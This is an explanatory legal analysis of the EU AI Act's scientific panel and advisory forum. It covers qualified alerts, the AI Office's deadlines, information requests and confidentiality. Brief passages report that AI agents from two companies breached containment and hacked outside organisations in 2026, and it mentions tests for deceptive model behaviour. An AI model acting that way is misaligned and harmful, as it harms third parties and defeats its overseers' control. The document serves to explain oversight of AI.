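# The EU AI Act's scientific panel and advisory forum: their powers, information and independence

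## What are the scientific panel and the advisory forum?

The scientific panel and the advisory forum are groups of outsiders who advise the authorities enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. The panel has 60 independent experts and focuses on the most capable AI models. It can send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a formal warning about a particular model. The forum has 174 appointed members from industry, civil society and academia, and gives opinions on the Act as a whole when the Commission or the member states' representatives ask. The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026, two months before it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models.

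### The rules and who enforces them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are roughly finished products, and sorts them by risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices at the top level of risk, including social scoring. The next level is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, followed by uses with limited or minimal risk. A separate chapter covers the models that companies build these products on. The panel works mainly on that chapter, while the forum's remit covers the whole Act.

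Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions in Article 3. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The panel's alerts must concern a general-purpose AI model, so it is doubtful whether the panel could send one about a model that a laboratory has not yet released.

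The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A provider can be based anywhere, so a Californian laboratory that sells access to its model in France is a provider under the Act.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that companies build on the model.

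Nobody can measure that property directly, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) explains that the Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute, based on criteria such as its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the size of its dataset and its number of registered users. Either way, Article 55 places extra duties on the provider, which must assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

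The Commission is the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose AI models and acts through its AI Office. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3 treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission, so a warning to the AI Office is legally a warning to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale against EU rules, oversee most AI systems. The AI Board, made up of one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps the national authorities apply the Act consistently.

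The Commission's powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models run from mild to severe:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, along with anything further it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself and demand access for that purpose. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel.
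3. **Request measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. At the far end, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. **Fine the provider (Article 101).** The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers breaches of the Act and also refusals to hand over information, open the model for evaluation or carry out a measure, so a "request" under the earlier articles has a penalty behind it.

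These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers' duties began a year earlier, so the Commission had no means of enforcing them for the first twelve months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people when enforcement began. The panel has 60 members, though they work on it part-time alongside other jobs.

### The appointments of June 2026

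The panel's legal basis is Article 68. According to *Recital 151* in the Act's preamble, the panel is meant to support enforcement, particularly the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose AI models. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* of 7 March 2025, which allows up to 60 experts. The Commission filled every seat. It took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and announced the names more than eight months later.

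The scientific panel had to include at least one expert from every EU country and every country of the European Free Trade Association. No country could have more than three experts, and at least 80% of the panel had to come from these countries. Members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their employers. Most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission.

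The scientific panel advises the AI Office on which models pose a systemic risk and how to test them, and helps national authorities that ask for it. It can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model.

Article 67 of the Act provides for the advisory forum. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms that it can renew once. At the request of the Commission or the AI Board, the forum writes opinions, recommendations and other contributions. These supply technical expertise and the views of affected groups on any part of the Act, from technical standards to practical difficulties in applying it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the press release for the appointments to both bodies, describes the forum's advice as "independent technical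 expertise". The word "independent" is generous, because companies subject to the Act can be members.

Both bodies were appointed late. The chapter of the Act that contains Articles 67 and 68 has applied since 2 August 2025, but neither body had any members until ten months later. The panel missed no chance to send an alert, because Article 90, which governs alerts, took effect only on 2 August 2026. However, the delay left the panel's 60 members, many of whom did not know one another, with two months to organise themselves before that date.

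### Where the two bodies came from

Neither body appears in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. That text provided for one advisory body, a European Artificial Intelligence Board made up of national supervisory authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Board could invite outside experts to its meetings, but outsiders had no other role. The proposal also had no rules for the models the panel now works on. A commentary on the final law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the models' later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

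The EU's two lawmaking institutions then proposed different changes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022. It wanted the Board to have a permanent subgroup as a platform for stakeholders. It also wanted a central pool of independent experts, which the Commission would set up if the Board asked for one. Member states could ask these experts for help with enforcement and might have to pay for it.

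The European Parliament adopted a more ambitious plan in June 2023. Its AI Office would have been an independent EU body with its own legal personality, and an advisory forum of companies, civil society groups, trade unions, employers and academics would have advised it. Parliament got the forum, which became an adviser to the Commission and the Board, but the AI Office became part of the Commission.

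Negotiators added the scientific panel last, as part of the compromise on general-purpose AI models they reached in December 2023. Under that deal, the most capable models would face binding duties, the Commission would enforce them centrally, and independent scientists would help it judge which models were dangerous. The Council's public summary of 9 December 2023 listed the panel and its task of monitoring material safety risks. The full text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024 had a separate article on the panel's alerts. The Council's older idea of a pool of experts survives in Article 69, under which member states can call on the panel's members for help and may have to pay fees for it.

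These different origins partly explain why the two bodies have such unequal powers. The forum exists because both institutions wanted affected groups to be heard, and a right to give opinions could satisfy that wish. The panel was a response to the worry that officials might fail to notice a dangerous model in a fast-moving field. An expert body that could speak only when officials asked it a question would have done little to help.

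### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU has since amended the Act once, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a simplification law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed almost nothing about either body. It amends no articles between 64 and 69 or between 77 and 95, so Articles 67 and 68 keep their original wording, as do Article 90 on alerts and the three articles on requesting information, evaluating models and requesting measures.

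The one direct change is to the fees member states pay for expert help. Article 69(2) used to leave the structure and level of these fees to the Commission's detailed rules, but now ties them to the rate the Commission itself pays the experts. A national authority therefore knows in advance what an expert will cost, but it gains no new right to the panel's help.

The Omnibus has larger indirect effects. It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors for this work, and it does not have to choose them from the panel. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so its resources still depend on the budget.

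The Omnibus also postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This affects the forum more than the panel. Three quarters of the forum's first term will have passed before any of those obligations apply, and until then it can only advise on preparing for them. The rules on general-purpose AI models are already enforceable.

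Another new provision is a useful comparison for both bodies. A market surveillance authority that suspects a breach involving an AI system under the AI Office's sole supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, state either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The national authority therefore has formal standing, meaning a legal right to start or take part in a procedure, and the AI Office has a duty to respond.

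The panel's position is less clear. According to *Recital 163*, a passage of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, qualified alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, and an article prevails where it differs from a recital. The forum has no comparable power, since it can give formal opinions only on request. Both arrangements fall well short of tripartism, the proposal by the regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite to give public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations and the power to enforce. How far short depends on whether the panel and the forum give outsiders formal standing in the enforcement of the AI Act or only a channel for advice, which the Act's wording does not settle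 by itself.

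## How does a qualified alert work?

The scientific panel can send a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular general-purpose AI model, if at least 31 of its 60 members vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers or close the alert. Article 90 of the AI Act gives the panel the power to send alerts, and the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 (the panel regulation) sets out the procedure. The panel regulation has only 20 articles, so article numbers above 20 refer to the AI Act.

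### The grounds for an alert

Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for being classified as a model with systemic risk.

The risk ground covers any general-purpose AI model, whether or not the Commission has classified it. Article 90 does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". On an ordinary reading, they exclude warnings about AI in general and about dangers that nobody can tie to a particular model. Test results showing that a model can break into hospital networks would easily qualify, but a forecast that models of its kind will destroy jobs probably would not. "At Union level" presumably excludes harm confined to one company or town. The panel does not have to show that harm has already happened.

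To send an alert on the classification ground, the panel only needs reason to suspect that a model has high-impact capabilities, for instance because it matches the leading models on benchmarks or because its training compute seems to exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The panel doesn't have to identify a specific danger. This test is hard to apply to the second condition in Article 51, which a model meets only once the Commission has decided that it is equivalent to the most capable models. Before that decision, the panel can hardly suspect that the condition is met. Recital 163 is better worded because it refers to criteria that "would lead to a classification", so the panel can presumably send an alert about a model that it thinks the Commission ought to classify.

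"Reason to suspect" is necessarily a low standard because the panel cannot compel a provider to hand over anything, although it can ask the AI Office to do so. Its members will often have to rely on published evaluations and on tests they can run as ordinary users of the model.

An alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, such as evidence it has gathered itself. The contact point requirement refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", but an alert on the classification ground will usually concern a model that nobody has classified yet. Rejecting an alert because of this small mismatch in wording would be perverse.

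### Preparing an alert and voting on it

Article 7 of the panel regulation allows members to start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. It sets no minimum number, so two or three members could begin without asking the AI Office or the panel's chair. They would be unpaid, since the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests.

Panel members' right to start work on an alert unprompted looks like an improvement on the European Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (2024). The Commission published the draft on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing regulation on establishment of a scientific panel*. One comment, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), reproduces the draft's paragraph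 on preparing alerts with suggested edits. That paragraph let the panel's Secretariat appoint a rapporteur and contributors to write an alert, but did not mention members starting one themselves. The AI Office runs the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Under the final text, the AI Office cannot block an alert by appointing nobody to write it.

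If at least three members ask, the chair may also have the Secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from stakeholders. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing about one suspicious model would alert its provider. Hearings therefore seem better suited to a type of risk, such as cyberattacks, than to a single case. The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry before every alert. The final text leaves consultation optional, which is probably wise because the panel may have to act fast.

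The vote is the hardest step. Article 18 requires "at least a simple majority of the members", which means a majority of the whole panel, not just of those who vote. The European Commission lists 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. A vote of 30 to 2 would fail, because missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. Members also have different specialisms, so an expert in compute measurement may have to judge evidence about cyberattacks. If they abstain because they doubt their own expertise, that also counts against the alert.

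The panel's rules of procedure could make 31 votes easier to reach. Article 8 requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, members who never answered might count as supporters. It is doubtful that this would satisfy Article 18, which calls for a majority decision. The panel adopts the rules, but the Secretariat proposes them and must agree to them, so the AI Office, which receives the alerts, has a say in how the panel votes on them. The regulation requires the rules to be public. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' biographies and declarations but not the rules.

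The 2024 draft required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessary, because an alert does not automatically lead to a model's classification, and that it could cause deadlock. The Commission switched to a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 40 votes. The regulation's preamble still justifies the majority requirement by citing an alert's "possible implications" for the provider. Those implications are real but limited, since the AI Office can close a weak alert within two weeks. Failing to send an alert could do much more harm. The best argument for requiring a majority is probably that officials will take an alert more seriously if most of the panel supports it.

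### What the AI Office must do

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw it later. Article 19 then requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any measures under Articles 91 to 93, which cover requesting information, evaluating a model and requesting changes from its provider. If the AI Office launches none of these measures, it must close the alert and cannot keep it open while monitoring the model's behaviour. A single request for documents counts as a measure.

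The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act, though any investigation that follows can take much longer. At any point before deciding, the AI Office can demand more information. The alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives, when the two weeks start again.

The deadline's main weakness is that Article 19 does not limit how often the AI Office can ask for more information. The only condition is that the information should help to substantiate the warning. An AI Office that was short of staff, or reluctant to confront a provider, could keep an alert incomplete for months. The article also sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

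It is also unclear, though this is a smaller problem, who should answer the AI Office's questions for the panel and whether the answer needs a vote. Under Article 19, the AI Office puts its questions to the "requesting member", who must substantiate "the request". But an alert is not a request, and the whole panel issues it. The drafters probably copied the sentence from Article 16, which uses almost the same wording for requests for assistance, where a single rapporteur does make the request. If the AI Office only wants the data behind a test, the members who wrote the alert can presumably send it, but the rules of procedure ought to specify who can approve a change to the alert's main claim.

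The AI Office must inform the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, before launching a measure. It must also consult the Board before evaluating a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Board cannot veto the measure or the evaluation.

Once the AI Office has decided to act on an alert, the Secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel, in consultation with the chair, to advise the Commission on the measures. These three advisers need not be the people who wrote the alert, and the AI Office helps choose them through the Secretariat.

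### A worked example

Suppose a company releases a model in the EU in early January 2027. Its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, so the law does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities, and the company has not notified the Commission. A panel member finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks about as well as models the Commission classifies as posing systemic risk.

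| Date | What happens | AI Office's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | The member shares her results, and four colleagues agree to prepare an alert with her. | None |
| Monday 8 February | The panel votes 33 to 9, with 18 members not voting. It sends the alert the same day. | Monday 22 February |
| Thursday 18 February | The AI Office asks for the full test records and a comparison with two other models. The alert is now incomplete. | None |
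| Monday 8 March | The panel sends the records and the comparison. The alert is complete again. | Monday 22 March |
| Friday 19 March | The AI Office informs the AI Board and decides to request documents from the company. The Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. | Met |

EU rules on counting days could shift these deadlines slightly. The request of 18 February moves the deadline by four weeks, because the panel takes 18 days to answer and the ten days that the AI Office had already used no longer count.

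Even though the AI Office meets every deadline in this example, almost ten weeks pass between the first suspicion and a formal demand for documents. The panel takes about two thirds of that time, spending four weeks writing the alert and two and a half answering questions. The AI Office takes the rest. The company can sell the model throughout. The five members would have gained little by leaving out the test records to send the alert sooner, because the process is quickest when the AI Office has no questions to ask.

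### What an alert adds in law

The Commission can request information, evaluate models and classify them without waiting for an alert. Article 92 mentions evaluations "in particular" after an alert, which implies that the Commission can also evaluate models without one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers evaluations and fines, confirms that the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures without an alert, such as keeping a model off the market, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

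The panel can also influence enforcement without a qualified alert. In autumn 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents in which their models had breached containment. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a European Commission news item of 25 November 2026, says that panel members contributed questions to these requests and doesn't mention an alert. When the AI Office is already worried about a model, this is quicker than having 60 people vote on an alert.

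An alert matters more when the AI Office is not worried enough. It obliges the Office to evaluate the warning and either act on it or close it, whereas a panel member who emails an official about a dangerous model has no right to a decision. If officials then request access to the model, they must state their purpose and reasons, and the alert would supply reasons that most of the panel had endorsed.

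Arguably, an alert does more than this. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and only if documents have not settled the question. Article 90, however, lets the Commission use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If that phrase is a separate legal basis, an alert would let the AI Office test an unclassified model straight away, which it could not otherwise do.

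The argument for this reading is that the sentence would otherwise add almost nothing, because the Commission has the powers anyway. The argument against it is that those powers come with conditions, and nothing in Article 90 sets the conditions aside. The second argument seems stronger, and a provider facing a fine for refusing access would have every reason to raise it in court. A cautious AI Office would therefore begin with documents, as it did in the worked example. If the documents left it unclear whether the company should have notified the Commission of its model, the AI Office could then evaluate the model to check compliance with that duty.

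### From an alert to designation

Designation is the Commission's decision that a model poses systemic risk. It brings the extra duties of Article 55, so it may be the most valuable result of an alert about an unclassified model. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can make this decision on its own initiative ("ex officio") or after a qualified alert.

Article 52 gives the Commission two routes to designating a model. One applies when a provider fails to report its model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. If it doesn't, and the Commission finds out some other way, the Commission can designate the model. Recital 113 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, connects this route to the panel, whose alerts are meant to make the AI Office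 aware of models it may have missed.

The other route is for models that do not meet the ordinary test but have equivalent capabilities or impact. Here the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, some of which outsiders can estimate. SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), a copy of the annex, shows that the Commission can judge the scale of training partly from its estimated cost, duration or energy use. A panel could make a reasonable case on those points without access to the provider's records.

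The articles are inconsistent about which qualified alerts can lead to designation. Article 51 refers to qualified alerts without restriction, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page allows designation only after an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", the risk ground. It omits point (b), the classification ground, even though an alert on that ground is a claim that the Commission should classify the model. This looks like a mistake in the cross-reference. It should not stop the Commission from acting on a good alert, because Recital 113 supports the broader reading and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The panel would still be sensible to cite both grounds whenever its evidence supports them. Article 92 also mentions only alerts on the risk ground, but that makes more sense because it concerns investigations of models that already have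 the systemic-risk label.

Because of a gap in Article 19 of the panel regulation, the AI Office may have to close an alert even when the Commission acts on it. The article requires the office to close an alert unless it launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93, but designation of a model falls under Article 52. If the panel's evidence were strong enough for the Commission to designate the model without further inquiry, the AI Office would formally have to close the alert.

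A provider designated under the Annex XIII route can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after the decision, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The panel has no matching right to ask the Commission to reconsider a refusal to designate, but nothing in Article 90 or the panel regulation prevents it from sending a second alert.

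### Closing an alert without giving reasons

Article 19 of the panel regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert, but the regulation does require reasons for other refusals. Under Article 14, the AI Office must give its reasons to a national authority if it turns down that authority's request for the panel's help. Under Article 16, it must give its reasons to the panel if it turns down the panel's request for assistance in getting information from a provider. One third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request under Article 16, while an alert needs 31 votes.

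Article 19 does not expressly require the AI Office to tell the panel that it has closed the alert. The panel would presumably find out through the secure interface, which must have a function for closing alerts. The AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on requests for assistance and its decisions on them, but for alerts it only has to inform the Board of measures. A closed alert involves no measures, so the member states' representatives on the Board might never learn that most of the panel had voted to send a warning.

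Unless the AI Office gives reasons for closing an alert, the panel cannot tell whether the Office found its evidence weak, thought the risk small or lacked the staff to pursue it, and so cannot tell what a second alert would need. Enforcement authorities usually have wide discretion over which cases to pursue, and the reasons could reveal trade secrets or the Office's plans for an investigation. That would justify keeping them from the public, but hardly from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality. General principles of EU law may still require some explanation, which would matter if anyone challenged a closure.

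A downstream provider, which is a company that builds its product on someone else's model, can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must let the complainant give its views before closing them without a fine, under the regulation on fines it adopted in July 2026. The panel has no such right when proceedings began with an alert.

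In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that the 2024 draft regulation set no deadlines for handling the panel's requests and did not provide for publishing the AI Office's decisions. It proposed a time limit and a web page giving the decisions on those requests and the reasons for them. The Future of Life Institute, also commenting on the draft, asked for a public summary of the AI Office's decision on every alert, with trade secrets protected. The final regulation sets a two-week limit for both requests and alerts, but does not require the AI Office to publish its decisions on either.

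### Whether the public can see an alert

Article 12 of the panel regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act. It does not mention alerts, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against reading it to cover them.

The case for including alerts is that alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the panel. An alert gives the panel's reasoned view of a model, which is an opinion in the ordinary sense. Article 12 also begins with a general rule that the panel must work transparently.

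The drafting history makes it more likely that the duty to publish in Article 12 does not cover qualified alerts. The 2024 draft, as quoted by the actuaries' association AAE (2024), referred to "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts", so the drafters saw alerts as separate from opinions. The Future of Life Institute then proposed that the Secretariat also publish alerts, after removing anything that would identify the model or its provider. The Commission had this proposal when it left alerts out of Article 12.

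Even if it did, many alerts would stay secret. Article 12 makes an exception where publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests, and a detailed account of how a model can be misused could fall under any of these. There are also good reasons not to publish such an account before the provider has fixed the problem. Removing names, as the Future of Life Institute suggested, would give limited protection, because so few companies make the most capable models that readers could often guess which one the panel meant. Publishing each alert after a delay would avoid much of this difficulty, but the regulation has no rule for this. If members publish an alert containing confidential information themselves, the Commission can dismiss them for breaching confidentiality.

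The provider may not get to read the alert either. A provider facing a fine can see the Commission's file on its case, but the July 2026 rules exclude the scientific panel's correspondence and internal documents from that access. The Commission can still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. If an alert leads to designation, the model will normally appear on the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish under Article 52, but the Commission does not have to record there that an alert led to the designation.

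## What information can the scientific panel get?

The scientific panel can ask the European Commission to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model and to share the answer, but it has no power to question an AI company itself. The Commission may refuse. If it agrees, only the panel member leading the task and up to two helpers can read what the provider sends. Otherwise the panel depends on public documents, hearings, its members' own tests and whatever the AI Office chooses to tell it.

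### The request for assistance

Under Article 91(3) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission "may issue" a request for information to a provider after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel, if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Article 91(3) places those tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph lists the criteria for choosing members. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the Commission's panel regulation cites correctly.

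Articles 15 to 17 of the panel regulation set out the procedure, which they call a request for assistance:

1. A rapporteur, the member who leads one of the panel's tasks, writes the request. It names the rapporteur and contributors and states why they need the information.
2. At least one third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, authorises the rapporteur to send it.
3. The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, which start again if it asks the rapporteur for more information.
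4. If the AI Office is satisfied, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the provider a request for information. If it finds the panel's request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. Before the AI Office shares the provider's answer, the rapporteur must promise in writing to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it confidential.

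The rapporteur should find 20 supporters fairly easily, since the other 40 members cannot block a request. Proving necessity is harder, because she must show that a refusal "will prevent" her from carrying out her task. Read strictly, this would exclude documents that would only help her do it better. The AI Office could then refuse a request by arguing that public benchmarks are enough for the task.

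She must also show that she is asking for no more detail than she needs, even though she has never seen the documents. This is easier because the Act specifies much of what providers must write down. The Commission can demand the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, so she can ask for a particular item, such as a provider's own test results on cyberattacks.

Article 91(3) goes further in one respect than the Commission's ordinary power to request information. When the Commission acts for itself, it can demand material beyond the standard documentation only to check whether a provider complies with the Act. A request on the panel's behalf has to serve one of the panel's tasks, which according to the Future of Life Institute include developing methods for evaluating models. A rapporteur designing a better test for deceptive behaviour could therefore arguably find out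 how companies test for it now, even if nobody suspected them of a breach.

The AI Office has a second opportunity to refuse after the provider has answered. Article 17 lets it withhold the documents from the rapporteur if it foresees risks to data security or confidentiality, and does not expressly require it to give reasons. Officials could then act on documents that the panel could not see, even though a third of its members had wanted them.

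The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's assessment, so the whole process could take much longer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission then sets the provider's deadline, which it can extend under its July 2026 rules if the provider gives good reasons. The benefit of waiting is that a provider risks a fine if it sends misleading or incomplete information, whereas it faces no such risk under Article 91 for leaving an unfavourable result out of a blog post.

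### How members can vote on evidence they have not seen

Article 17 allows only the rapporteur and contributors to read the documents, and only for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend. The other members cannot read them, although the European Commission says all 60 panel members have signed confidentiality declarations. The rapporteur cannot simply forward the documents to the other members.

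This becomes a serious problem when an alert relies on the documents. With a rapporteur and two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who have not read the documents. The 20 members who authorised the request know what information the rapporteur was looking for, but not what she found in the documents.

The panel regulation does not specify how these members should judge the evidence. The rapporteur could report only her conclusion, for instance that the model exceeded the provider's own danger threshold for cyberattacks. But that conclusion might be the most sensitive fact in the file, so she would be wise to clear the wording with the AI Office first. Her colleagues could question her about her methods and compare her conclusion with public test results. The alert would not need to reproduce the documents, because the AI Office already has them.

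Most members would have to trust the three who had read the file. That may be enough, since an alert requires only "reason to suspect" a risk, and the word of three competent colleagues can be a good reason. Relying on them works less well if they disagree or if none is an expert on the risk in question. The AI Office also helps choose the three, so a panel that distrusted the Office's handling of a model might also distrust its choice of readers.

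The European Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines shows that wider access is possible. A provider facing a fine can name a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may normally read the Commission's file on the case without redactions. They must accept strict terms of disclosure, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises. In these proceedings, the Commission can also require whoever supplied a document to produce a non-confidential version that briefly describes each passage removed.

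None of this applies to the panel, but the Commission could adopt both methods for it. Opening a reading room to all 60 members before a vote would require an amendment to Article 17, but giving them a non-confidential version probably would not, because the article is meant to protect confidential material.

### Whether members who start their own alert can request documents

Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but only a rapporteur can make a request for assistance, and members cannot appoint one themselves. Article 7 of the panel regulation gives that power to the Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat, which the AI Office helps run. The preamble mentions the chair and the Secretariat. These provisions differ, but under each of them members need officials to act before they can ask for a provider's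 documents.

The text does not exclude information requests for alerts that members start themselves. A request must serve one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and alerting the AI Office is the first task on the Future of Life Institute's list. Recital 163, as published on the European Commission's website, describes the panel's alerts and then calls for a mechanism to give the panel the information necessary for "those tasks". The Commission may also appoint a rapporteur "for each task", so it can appoint one for a self-started alert, and nothing stops members from asking it to.

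However, they have no right to an appointment. The Commission has no deadline for answering them and no express duty to explain a refusal, and it could choose a rapporteur who was not involved in the alert. The regulation requires an appointment in connection with an alert only after the AI Office has decided to act on it, by which time the panel has already had to make its case.

It is debatable whether legislators meant only rapporteurs to be able to request the AI Office's assistance. *Article 68* required the Commission to make detailed rules for "the scientific panel and its members" to request it, so the Commission arguably narrowed that right by reserving it for rapporteurs. But the article also required the Commission to set conditions and procedures, and it is quite ordinary to make one named person responsible for a confidential request.

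The second view seems right but incomplete. If the Commission never appointed rapporteurs for self-started alerts, the condition could not be met and the mechanism would not serve the purpose Recital 163 gives it. The most sensible reading is that the Commission should appoint a rapporteur unless it has a good reason not to, such as a conflict of interest.

The panel's rules of procedure could close most of this gap. They must cover how the panel carries out its tasks, so they could require the Secretariat to appoint a rapporteur within a week whenever, say, five members start an alert. The Secretariat would have to agree to that, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has without seeing the rules. But the rules cannot let more members read a provider's documents, because the panel regulation sets that limit and they cannot override it.

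Without such a rule, members can send the alert without the documents and leave the AI Office to demand them. Or they can work with a rapporteur who already leads a related task, such as a study of cyber risk, and can request documents for it. She would have to promise in writing to use the documents only for the purposes in her request, so she should state there that her findings may go into an alert.

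### What reaches the AI Office but not the panel

The AI Office receives a great deal of information that does not go to the panel automatically. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Office. Many also follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the Office a safety framework, describing how they test for and limit severe risks, and a report on each model's risks. They may publish summaries of these documents, but the full versions are confidential.

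People outside the companies' management can also report to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the first formal requests date from 24 August 2026 and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

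Companies also sometimes send documents voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic did so after their agents hacked outside organisations in summer 2026, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports.

A request for assistance is a clumsy way for the panel to get this material, because it covers only information that the Commission demands from a provider. Article 15 does not mention documents already in the AI Office's files. If a rapporteur wanted to read an incident report, the Commission would formally have to ask the provider for it again, though in practice the AI Office would presumably just give her a copy. The procedure does not cover a whistleblower's message, because that does not come from the provider. If an employee told the AI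 Office that her company had hidden a failed safety test, the panel might never find out.

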